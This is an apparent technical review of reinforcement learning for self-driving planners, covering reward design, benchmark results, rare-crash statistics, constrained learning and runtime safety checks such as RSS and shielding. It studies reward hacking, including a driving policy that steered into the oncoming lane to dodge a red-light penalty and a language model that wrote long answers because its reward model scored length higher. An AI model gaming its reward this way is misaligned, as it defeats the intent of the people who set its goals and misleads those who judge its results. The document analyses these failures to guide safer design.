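DriveRL learns by PPO from a random start, in worlds built from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. In half of the worlds, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements, and in the rest they follow a simple rule that keeps a safe gap to the car in front. The simulation also makes a few of the vehicles ahead of DriveRL's car brake suddenly, because emergency stops are rare in recordings. The team describes the training as free of human demonstrations, although the destinations come from where the recorded driver went.

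The reward for each step is

$$r=(1-d)\left(\frac{q_1q_2q_3q_4q_5q_6}{110}+g\right)+h$$

The term *h* is the penalty for a serious failure. A collision gives −1, and leaving the road gives a penalty based on −2 that varies with speed. The value of *d* is 1 if the failure ends the run and 0 otherwise, and *g* is a one-off reward of 0.5 for reaching the destination. The six scores *q*, each between 0 and 1, cover keeping in lane, staying near the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding.

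Multiplying the scores means that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. A perfect step earns 1/110, or about 0.009, so a perfect run of 110 steps earns 1. If the car speeds enough to bring that score to zero, the step earns nothing, whereas averaging the six scores would still give five-sixths of the full reward if the other five were perfect.

In nuPlan, DriveRL outscored a replay of the recorded human driver in all six settings:

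| Scenarios | Other vehicles | Human replay | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | replayed | 93.53 | 95.16 |
| Hard set | replayed | 85.96 | 89.97 |
| Random set | replayed | 94.03 | 94.50 |
| Main set | reactive | 80.32 | 94.25 |
| Hard set | reactive | 68.80 | 89.18 |
| Random set | reactive | 75.86 | 95.00 |

The three reactive rows are a poor measure of human driving, because the simulated traffic departs from what was recorded and the replayed driver can't respond to the change. The fair comparison uses replayed traffic, where DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4 points.

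The policy can also search before it acts. It samples up to 64 actions, simulates each for one second and scores the result with the training reward and the critic. It replaces its usual choice only if another action scores better by a fixed margin. This raised the mean score across the six settings from 93.01 to 93.57.

Self-play brought no consistent gain. In four versions, the policy also drove up to ten other vehicles. One averaged 93.11, compared with 93.01 for the ordinary version, and the other three averaged between 92.2 and 92.4. *DriveZero* attributes this to the benchmark, where the reactive vehicles follow the same simple rule as in DriveRL's ordinary training, so learning to negotiate with other drivers doesn't raise the score. That is plausible, but the self-play versions also trained on a quarter as many worlds at once and for twice as many rounds, so the comparison doesn't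 isolate the effect of self-play.

The nuPlan score also does not count red-light violations. In a separate experiment, a reward for obeying red lights cut violations from 3.88% to 2.03% of scenes but lowered all six scores. The final DriveRL does not use this reward.

Xiaomi trained the vision network on ordinary photographs and driving images, without human labels. The network learned to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models, each strong in a different area, such as object boundaries or depth. The team then combined this network with DriveRL by distillation. For each recorded moment, DriveRL receives the exact positions and drives for four simulated seconds. The camera-based student receives the images from the same moment, proposes 64 paths, and learns to move the one closest to DriveRL's path even closer to it. A second part of the student learns to predict each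 path's score on NAVSIM's measures, and at test time the system picks the path with the highest predicted score.

DriveZero scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 after training on another 237,000 simulated scenes. With the extra scenes, it also set records of 57.1 on NAVSIM's harder second version and 46.6 on HUGSIM, where the previous best was 38.5. Without them, it scored 51.5 and 39.4 on those two benchmarks.

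DriveZero outscored the recorded human drivers on NAVSIM because it made more progress, not because it drove more safely. The human drivers never collided and scored 100 for collisions, against 99.2 for the best version of DriveZero. For progress, they scored 87.5 and DriveZero scored 92.5. In the team's examples, the human hesitates on a clear road and DriveZero drives on. The student had also trained to predict the measures NAVSIM uses to grade it.

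In the team's own comparison, students that copied human paths scored 93.92, and students that copied paths from DriveRL, the RL teacher, scored slightly less, 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when the team also had DriveRL drive to other destinations from the same starting point. A recording shows one route through a junction, but a trained policy can show how to turn left, turn right or go straight on. In this test, the teacher helped by supplying these extra routes rather than by driving better than people.

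### Letting the student drive

DriveZero's student learns only from recorded moments and never drives during training, so its errors can still compound, as in imitation learning. Rowe and colleagues addressed this in Gigapixel with DAgger. Their student drives every vehicle in the scene using the simple rendered images. At each moment the simulator copies the scene, and a teacher policy with exact inputs drives on from there. The student learns to output the path the teacher took, including from positions its own mistakes led to.

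With a small vision network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from pixels to pass a score of 60 in Gigapixel's own driving test. The comparison leaves out the 25 billion steps the teacher had already practised. Each of those steps took little compute, because the teacher has only 2.7 million parameters and receives lists instead of images.

The student must still be adapted to real camera images, which look very different from Gigapixel's coloured boxes. The group paired real photographs from NAVSIM with Gigapixel drawings of the same moments. They froze the planning part of the network and trained only the vision part, so that a photograph would produce the same internal features and the same path as its drawing. On HUGSIM, a version of the student that outputs a single path scored 33.2. The score fell to 18.5 without the requirement to match the internal features,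 and to 15.8 when the planning part was also free to change.

Training in simulation improved the simpler model most. The single-path version scored 33.2, against 20.7 for the same network trained to copy human driving. The version that chooses among 64 paths scored 38.5, against 35.7. In HUGSIM's most extreme scenarios, where other cars try to cause collisions, the copying model scored higher, with 32.5 against 21.6. Rowe and colleagues found that it tends to drive fast, which lets it outrun the attackers, while the simulation-trained model gives way and gets stuck. Across all scenarios, the copying model's average speed at collision was 5.3 metres a second, against 1.95 for the simulation-trained model.

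### Improving a camera model directly

Researchers can avoid the teacher by starting with a model that already drives from images. The model then has much less to learn through RL, which matters when each step takes a lot of compute.

In CLEAR, Shi and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model to copy an expert in CARLA, then froze its vision and language parts and used PPO to train a small network on top. The frozen model proposes a path and a speed. The small network shifts the path sideways at four points ahead of the car and adjusts the speed, within fixed limits. For example, if the proposed path passes 30 centimetres from a van, the network might move the nearest points half a metre to the left and cut the speed by 3 metres a second. The reward is progress along the route, scaled down for minor faults, with a large penalty for a collision or running a red light.

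RL helped a newer underlying model about as much as it had helped SimLingo. On CARLA's 36 long routes, the driving score rose from 18.43 to 39.89, and the success rate again rose from 0% to 25%, or nine routes. The car covered 47% of the average route, up from 21%. The score was 33.91 when the small network controlled the steering and pedals directly instead of correcting the path. Shi and colleagues suggest that direct control discards what the model had learned about paths.

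The score rose with more training, from 12.72 after 10 million steps, which was lower than before RL began, to 25.31 after 40 million and 39.89 after 100 million. The larger runs also used larger batches, so more steps may not be the only reason, but nothing suggests that the gains had stopped. Three-quarters of the routes still ended in failure, even though the model had trained on images from the same simulator from the start.

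Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the practice scenes in *RAD* look real by reconstructing 4,305 short recordings of risky, dense traffic with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents a scene as many small coloured blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. The policy first learned to copy 2,000 hours of human driving. It then practised in 3,968 of the reconstructions, with four steps of PPO for every step of further imitation. The reward consisted of penalties for hitting something and for straying from the human's path.

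The policy collided in about 30 of the 337 reconstructions that Gao and colleagues kept for testing, a collision ratio of 0.089. Three earlier systems trained by imitation had ratios between 0.270 and 0.341. The fairest comparison is with the group's own policy trained by imitation alone, which collided in about 77 scenes, a ratio of 0.229. A policy trained by RL without further imitation had a ratio of 0.143. Gao and colleagues chose these scenes because they were dangerous, so the ratios don't estimate how often the policy would crash in ordinary traffic.

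After a collision, PPO lowers the probability of the action the car took, but it does not directly show which alternative would have been better. Gao and colleagues added a term that raises the probability of all braking actions when the collision was ahead, and similar terms for steering. Without these terms, the collision ratio was 0.249, no better than imitation.

One of the terms makes accelerating more likely if the collision came from behind. This is questionable because the other vehicles in these reconstructions replay their recorded movements and never brake for the car. A policy that slows for the van sooner than the human did may be hit from behind by a vehicle that would have stopped in reality, and training would then push the policy to drive faster. Gao and colleagues list the lack of reactive traffic among their limitations.

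### What each route assumes about perception errors

A planner that learned from exact positions meets its first real detection errors when it leaves the simulator. The systems differ in how much of this they deal with during training:

| System | Input during RL | Errors the policy meets in RL | Link to real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | object lists | random noise in the car's own state and movement | none |
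| DriveZero | object lists from recordings | errors in the recorded lists | student trained on recorded camera images |
| Gigapixel | object lists, for the teacher | none from a camera | vision part retrained on paired images |
| CLEAR | CARLA images | mistakes of its own vision network in CARLA | none in training |
| RAD | reconstructed real scenes | mistakes of its own vision network, plus flaws in the reconstruction | trained on real images first |

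Gigaflow's noise teaches a policy to allow for small inaccuracies. Its developers note that the policy coped with missing traffic-light states and objects that appear at the last moment in the nuPlan and Waymax data, but that a real system would need a much more accurate model of sensing. Practice with positions that are wrong by 20 centimetres doesn't prepare a policy for a pedestrian who is missing from the list of objects for two seconds.

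Distillation adds a problem because the teacher may react to things that the student's images don't show. Suppose the student meets ten similar parked vans, and at three of them a woman is about to step out from behind the van. A teacher whose list includes her slows for those three. The student can't tell which vans to slow for, because the images look alike. If it outputs one path and is trained to minimise the average absolute distance from the teacher's path, its best answer is to keep its speed every time, as the teacher does at the other seven vans, which is the mistake the planner in the street example has to avoid.

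DriveZero's design could partly solve this problem. Its 64 proposals can include both a slow and a fast path, and its scoring part learns how often each kind of path leads to a collision. A fast path that collides in three cases out of ten should get a lower predicted score than a slow one. *DriveZero* did not test this case. The student also receives only the current camera frame, so it has no record of a woman who was visible a second ago.

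A policy that learns by RL from its own images doesn't have this mismatch, because it trains on its own collisions and can learn to slow for vans in general. Rowe and colleagues give this as a reason to keep working on RL from pixels. CLEAR and RAD already work this way, but only within the limits of what their images contain. CLEAR's vision network stays frozen during RL, so the corrections can use only what the network already extracts from the image. RAD's reconstructions are least reliable for pedestrians, in low light and from viewpoints the original car never had, such as the view after moving over to pass a van.

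Xiaomi trained the version of DriveRL that it put on real cars (covered in a later section) partly on recorded output from the cars' own perception software, so the training data included the kinds of errors the planner would meet on the road.

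## Why can rewarding good driving produce unsafe driving?

A planner trained by RL learns to collect reward, whether or not the reward reflects safe driving. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre it drives and loses 1,000 for every crash, while a car that stands still earns nothing. A policy that crashes every 2 kilometres earns 2,000 points and loses 1,000 for each crash, so it scores higher than one that never moves. Standing still scores higher only if the car would crash more than once per kilometre.

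A reward of one point per metre, with 1,000 points deducted per crash, can rank a reckless policy above a careful one. In an hour, a policy that averages 30 km/h and crashes once per 100 kilometres earns 30,000 − 300 = 29,700 points. A policy that averages 40 km/h and crashes once per 10 kilometres earns 40,000 − 4,000 = 36,000. Training would favour the faster policy, although it crashes ten times as often per kilometre.

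Many simulators end the run after a crash, so the car also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards, but this loss can be small. At 10 metres a second and ten decisions a second, the car earns 1 point per step, and with γ = 0.99 all its future driving is worth about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. Ending the run raises the total loss from a crash only from 1,000 to about 1,100 points. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cited a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. The penalty would have to be about 829 million points for standing still to score better than every policy that crashes more often than that.

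*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The fault in the example above is a penalty that is too low, not a loophole. Both faults have occurred in driving research.

### What published rewards pay for

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did similar calculations for rewards that other researchers had used. They reviewed 19 papers on RL for driving and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so the group wrote to the other nine teams for the missing details.

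They propose eight checks. Failing any of these four means that the reward has a fault:

- The reward should pay for results, such as arriving safely, and not for a way of driving, such as staying near the lane centre.
- If people agree that one drive is better than another, the reward should rank the two drives the same way.
- The crash risk at which driving scores no better than staying parked should be one that people would accept.
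- Trained policies should not show bad habits that the reward pays for.

The other four checks are for warning signs. A reward may leave out something that matters, such as passenger comfort, or count the same thing twice. Its designers may have adjusted it by trial and error until the trained policy looked good, or published an incomplete description of it.

For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and the car that crashed scored higher under seven of those. The table shows four of the nine, including the reward for LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds.

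| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues (CARLA) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Isele and colleagues | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −2,342 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Toromanoff and colleagues gave up to 1 point per step for driving at a target speed, and −1 when a run ended badly. Their penalty for a crash therefore cancelled the reward for one step, or a tenth of a second, of perfect driving.

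The rewards of Isele and colleagues and of LeTS-Drive rank the parked car above the crash. For these, Knox and colleagues worked out the probability *p* of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrival}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

With the figures for Isele and colleagues, *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Attempting the turn therefore earns more reward on average than waiting as long as fewer than 16.5% of attempts end in a crash. At that threshold, a car making 20-metre turns would crash once every 0.11 kilometres. This assumes the 20-second time limit used in trials with a clear view. When objects blocked the view, the limit was 60 seconds, so waiting lost 3 points instead of 1. By the same calculation, attempting the turn would then earn more than waiting unless about 35% or more of attempts ended in a crash.

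Under the LeTS-Drive reward, driving and not driving score equally at one crash per 1.02 kilometres. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for a crash, but their final figure follows only from −2,342, the value given by the reward's formula.) Even under this reward, the strictest of the nine, driving scores higher than not driving for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

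These sums depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they don't show how the trained cars drove. A safe arrival scores highest under all nine rewards, so training still discourages any crash the car can avoid with little loss of reward. The rewards can encourage unsafe driving when driving safely takes longer, as it does when the car should slow down for the parked van. They were also designed for simulators, including a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody.

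Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which means rewarding the car for how it drives. This speeds up learning because the car gets feedback well before it reaches its destination, but it can also encourage unsafe or inefficient driving. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over for a pedestrian. Jaritz and colleagues rewarded their racing car for staying near the centre of the track and reported that it therefore didn't take the best line through bends.

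Some forms of shaping are known not to change which policy is best. The standard form adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward at each step, where Φ scores how promising a state is, for instance by how close it is to the destination. A car that drives in circles then gains points on the way towards the destination and loses them on the way back. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

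Reward terms may also affect which inputs a policy uses. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compared policies in the V-Max simulator that had the same network and training data but different rewards. The share of attention on the planned route differed by a factor of two between two of the rewards, and it rose or fell with how strongly the policy was rewarded for navigation. The comparison isolates the reward as the cause of this difference, but attention weights are weak evidence of what drives a decision.

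### Why a larger penalty is hard to learn from

The obvious fix is to raise the penalty for crashing. One objection is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, so a huge penalty teaches it not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a policy that already drives passably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

They suggest that the proper value might be found by expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1, an assumption made here only for the arithmetic, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million kilometres.

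The other objection is statistical. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a manoeuvre such as overtaking, in which the total reward of an ordinary run lies between −1 and 1. A crash has probability *p* and a reward of −*r*, so it lowers the average reward by *pr*.

Take *p* as one in a million. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the average by 0.001, so a policy can make up for the crashes by completing very slightly more overtakes. For the crashes to matter as much as everything else, *r* has to be about 1/*p*, or a million. But the variance of the reward is then at least

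$$pr^2-(pr+1-p)^2\approx 1{,}000{,}000-4$$

The standard deviation of the reward per run is about 1,000, while the rewards of ordinary runs differ by at most 2. Estimating a policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,000,000/0.1² = 100 million runs. Without crashes, the variance would be at most 1, and 100 runs would be enough.

If a learner updated its policy after every 10,000 runs, 99% of its batches would contain no crash, so they would not penalize risky overtaking. In the other 1%, a single crash would lower the batch's average reward by 100, far more than any difference in driving skill could.

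RL methods usually reduce variance by subtracting a prediction of the reward, as PPO does with its critic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't help when crashes are rare, because the prediction has to be estimated from those same crashes and is just as unstable. They add that if a run ends in a crash with probability *p*, any method that learns from average reward needs about 1/*p* runs to encounter its first crash.

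Faster simulators have weakened that last point since 2016. A run in their example has about 250 steps, so a million runs take 250 million steps, which Gigaflow can simulate in under four minutes. But they wanted a crash probability of around one in a billion, and at that rate Gigaflow would need about 57 hours to produce one crash on average. A simulator can make crashes more common by starting from dangerous situations, as Gao and colleagues did with their reconstructed scenes, but the car then learns to balance speed against safety at a higher crash rate than it will meet on the road.

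Their remedy is to take safety out of the reward. A learned policy outputs what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and, for every other vehicle, whether to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. A planner that involves no learning then searches for the path that best fits these desires. Giving way, for example, means reaching the crossing point at least half a second after the other vehicle, and the planner penalizes paths that arrive sooner. Hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle's predicted position.

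The reward then only has to cover comfort and negotiation, and a crash no longer needs a penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this on a double merge, where cars from two roads have to cross each other's paths. They called it a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment, and gave no crash rates. The constraints apply only to objects on the list the planner receives, so they don't cover the woman behind the van if she is missing from it. The next section covers formal versions of these constraints.

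### Loopholes in the Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues trained their self-play policies with a reward modelled on Gigaflow's, on a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. The car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches. Hitting a vehicle or the edge of the road subtracts *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *v* is the speed in metres a second, and crossing the stop line at a red light subtracts *C*. Smaller terms penalise harsh acceleration and reward the car for moving, staying near the lane centre and pointing along the lane.

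For each car, the simulator draws a separate weight *C* between 0 and 1 for each of the three penalties, so the traffic includes both careful and careless drivers, as in Gigaflow. In the tests, the group set every weight to its maximum.

Even at its maximum, the crash penalty is small. A crash at 10 metres a second loses 2 points, which equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints. The waypoints are about five seconds of driving apart, so by a calculation like the one Knox and colleagues used, the penalty cancels the waypoint reward from about 400 metres of driving. This calculation leaves out discounting and the reward lost when the run ends.

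The reward weights did change behaviour. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of the collisions, although only about 19% of pairs of cars would include one by chance. But raising a weight stopped helping quite early. Once the weight for leaving the road passed 0.25, further increases did not change how often cars left it.

The policies had exact positions and map data in CARLA, as Gigaflow did, and scored far lower:

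| CARLA benchmark | LSTM policy | Attention policy | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The attention policy lost most of its points for running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving its route. It collided with vehicles and pedestrians 16 times across the three benchmarks, about as rarely as Gigaflow, so collisions don't explain the gap. The group watched recordings to find out why it made the other errors.

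In about 84% of 110 inspected red-light violations by the attention policy, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training reward did not penalise these cases because it penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

The other 16%, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane. The policy moved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

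The reward includes a term for driving against the direction of a lane, which might have prevented this, but its weights are small. If the simulator measures the car's angle against the oncoming lane, the term subtracts at most about 0.25 for each second on the wrong side of the road. That is as much as one waypoint earns, and a quarter of the penalty for crossing the red line. Sisask and colleagues note that Gigaflow ran very few red lights, although as far as they know its reward handles them in much the same way. So a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole in its reward, and they don't know why theirs did.

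Stop signs show what happens when a reward omits a rule. The Tartu map stores stop lines and give-way lines as one type. Give-way lines are much more common there, so the group chose not to penalise crossing either. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the junction or none that the car had to deal with.
- In 24%, the car did stop to give way, but before or after the sign.
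- In 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The 62% look harmless because the policy had the exact position of every vehicle. A real car at a junction with a blocked view can't detect whether the road is empty.

The group also built tests on the Tartu map. In 63 scenarios, a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would have collided if neither had changed speed. They never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. This can be safe when the same policy drives both cars, but a human driver on the side road would expect to wait.

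The reward has no term for how the car treats pedestrians, so passing closely in front of or behind one carries no penalty. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped before the crossing in 14%, drove past behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The policy did learn other rules without a specific reward, such as changing lanes before a turn, which it did in 127 of 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane.

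Sisask and colleagues propose penalizing cars that drive through a junction while the light is red, which would close the oncoming-lane loophole, and cars that pass pedestrians waiting to cross. They haven't found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line, so for that rule they suggest adding human driving data to self-play, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

### Rewards that multiply instead of adding

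A simpler reward gives a policy fewer terms to exploit. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) started from Roach, an earlier RL planner for CARLA, whose reward adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. The target speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Most stopped doing this with more training, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

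Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with

$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{t,i}-T$$

Here *RC* is the percentage of the route the car completed in that step. Each factor *p* is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and lower if it breaks the rule. A collision or a red-light violation ends the run with *T* = 1. The whole route is worth 100 points, and a car stopped at a green light earns none while it waits.

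Their PPO results depended on the batch size for each update. With 256 steps per batch, the Roach reward gave a driving score of 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024, the Roach reward's score fell to 2 and the simple one's rose to 38. The group suspects that larger batches reduce the noise that would otherwise help a policy escape a bad strategy, in this case not driving. Large batches make it practical to run many simulators at once, and after 300 million steps the simple reward reached 64 on 36 long routes, compared with 22 for the original Roach.

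PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules, still scored 73 on the same routes and hit other vehicles half as often, but it has an unrealistic advantage because it has advance information about which dangerous situation is coming. All of these planners received exact positions in simulation. Shi and colleagues used the same form of reward to train CLEAR, which drives from camera images and still failed most of these routes.

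The simple reward removes the loophole at green lights, but it fails the ranking check of Knox and colleagues because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept *T* small so that the car wouldn't lose points for setting off early in training. They also wanted the reward to match CARLA's driving score, which also gives a car that crashes halfway more points than one that never moves.

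DriveRL's reward in *DriveZero* also multiplies its terms, and it passes the ranking check. A car that stands still in its lane can keep all six driving-quality scores perfect and earn 1 point over a run. A car that reaches the destination earns 1.5, and one that crashes halfway ends with −0.5. Without discounting, driving earns as much on average as standing still when one run in four ends in a crash. The trained policy crashed far less often than that and scored 99.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions on NAVSIM, probably because avoiding a crash in these scenes seldom means giving up much progress.

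### Capping crashes instead of pricing them

Constrained RL spares designers from having to choose a penalty. They set a limit *d* on the crash rate, and training looks for the policy with the most reward whose crash rate *C* stays within it. In practice the learner maximises *R* − λ(*C* − *d*) and adjusts the penalty λ as it goes:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(C-d)\big)$$

*IR³* (2026), which applies the method to language models, compares λ to a thermostat. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 runs, λ is 10 and the step size α is 500. If the policy crashes five times per 1,000 runs, λ rises to 12. If the rate then falls to one crash per 2,000 runs, λ drops to 11.75.

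A limit on the crash rate is easier to justify than a penalty for each crash, but the learner still has to measure the rate. If the limit is one crash in a million runs and the policy just meets it, about 99 in 100 batches of 10,000 runs contain no crash, and λ falls slightly after each. A batch with one crash then has a crash rate 100 times the limit, and λ jumps. Rare crashes therefore give the constraint estimate the high variance they previously gave the reward. A limit on the average rate also allows a policy to be dangerous in one rare situation if it is safe enough everywhere else.

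A stricter version restricts what the policy may do at each moment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the car can choose only from actions that a separate calculation has found acceptable. The trained policy had no collisions in the reported tests, but neither did a policy that picked at random from the same actions. The safety therefore came from the restriction, and training only made the car more efficient. Hard braking was also always safe in the test scenario, but on a busy road a car behind may be too close for that.

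### Rewards learned from people

Designers can also learn the reward from human judgements instead of writing it themselves. One driving benchmark scores a planned path by its closeness to paths that human raters have graded. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways a policy trained directly on this score could exploit it.

The benchmark compares positions only at three and five seconds, so a path could swerve at four seconds without losing points. It also takes the best match among up to three graded paths, so a policy could learn to aim for whichever highly graded path is easiest to match. The researchers closed the loopholes they had thought of by comparing positions at every second from one to five during training and replacing the best match with a weighted average. The weights depend only on the raters' grades, which the policy can't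 influence.

A language model could grade the driving in place of people, but its errors would become part of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a language model that learned to write long explanations because its reward model gave longer ones higher scores. A later section describes driving policies that exploit a learned judge.

Knox and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Many methods for learning a reward learn only its weights, so people still have to choose what it measures. Neural networks can avoid that choice, but there is no obvious way to test the learned reward without already knowing the right one. The group suggests applying its checks to learned rewards too. For example, an engineer could use the reward to score a parked car, a crash halfway and a safe arrival, and see whether the scores come out in the right order. That test covers only the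 drives someone thought to include, so it would miss behaviour nobody anticipated, such as a car going round the end of a stop line.

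## Can a separate check keep a learned planner safe?

A runtime checker is a separate program that tests each action the planner proposes before the car carries it out. A policy that has learned to go round the end of a stop line would do no harm if the checker blocked the manoeuvre. The checker works the same way whatever reward the policy trained on. It also lets engineers take safety out of the reward, where rare crashes make learning very noisy.

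Safety checks differ in how they handle unsafe actions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes masking, replacement and projection. Masking lets the policy choose only from actions that have already passed the check. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for one known to be safe, often braking, and projection changes it to the closest safe action. If a policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² when anything above 0.5 m/s² is unsafe, replacement might make the car brake hard, while projection would reduce the acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

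*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a common arrangement called the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives most of the time, but a decision module switches to a simpler controller when the situation is becoming critical and switches back once the danger has passed. Engineers then have to prove only that the decision module and the simple controller are safe, so the complex controller can be a neural network that nobody can verify. The proof covers only the situations that the safety rules describe, and the learned planner drives unchecked in all others.

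### A minimum following distance

The best-known rules of this kind are responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye. For one car following another in a single lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

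Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b_r* or more. The front car brakes at *b_f* or less. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, assuming the worst case, in which it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the distance the front car covers while it stops, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

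Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead. The terms are 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. Other braking rates change the result a great deal:

| Rear car brakes by at least | Front car brakes by at most | Minimum gap |
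|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | stops instantly | 65.4 m |

Under RSS, the rear car must make a "proper response" if the gap falls below the minimum. Once the response time has passed, it must brake by at least *b_r* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b_f*.

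The proof also needs the rear car's assumed braking to be weaker than the front car's, a condition that Hasuo calls crucial. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car would gain about 1.9 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so the cars would collide if they started closer than that.

Similar rules cover lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. They guarantee that the car won't cause a crash, but it can still be in one. For example, a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

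### Shielding a policy

RL researchers call this kind of separate safety check a shield. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one from a safety rule in formal logic and a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. They treat the problem as a game against the surroundings and work out in advance the states from which the car can always obey the rule. The shield then allows only actions that lead to those states.

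Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second, 11 metres from a stopped van that blocks the lane. It makes ten decisions a second and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The shield lets it keep its speed for one more step, which leaves exactly 10 metres. Keeping its speed for a second step would leave 9 metres, so the shield then permits only full braking. A checker that tested only whether the next step ends in a collision would let the car keep its speed until it was a metre from the van.

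A shield can come before the policy and supply a list of safe actions, or come after it and correct unsafe ones. Either kind can run during training as well as on the road. During training it prevents the crashes that trial and error would otherwise cause, but the policy may come to depend on it. Xu and colleagues warn that a policy that relies on a filter keeps outputting unsafe actions. They therefore use their own check as a reward term in early training, as a filter while driving, and as a filter during further training on new maps.

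Their filter predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route, and finds the smallest gap in that prediction. It then changes the policy's action as little as possible while limiting how fast that gap can shrink. Older filters check only one step ahead, and in dense traffic they can reach a point where no available braking or steering meets their safety condition.

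In simulations of a real roundabout and a real junction, the filter prevented every collision that the unfiltered policies caused. On recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. But the guarantee assumes that all vehicles cooperate and share their positions and routes without delay, which human drivers don't do.

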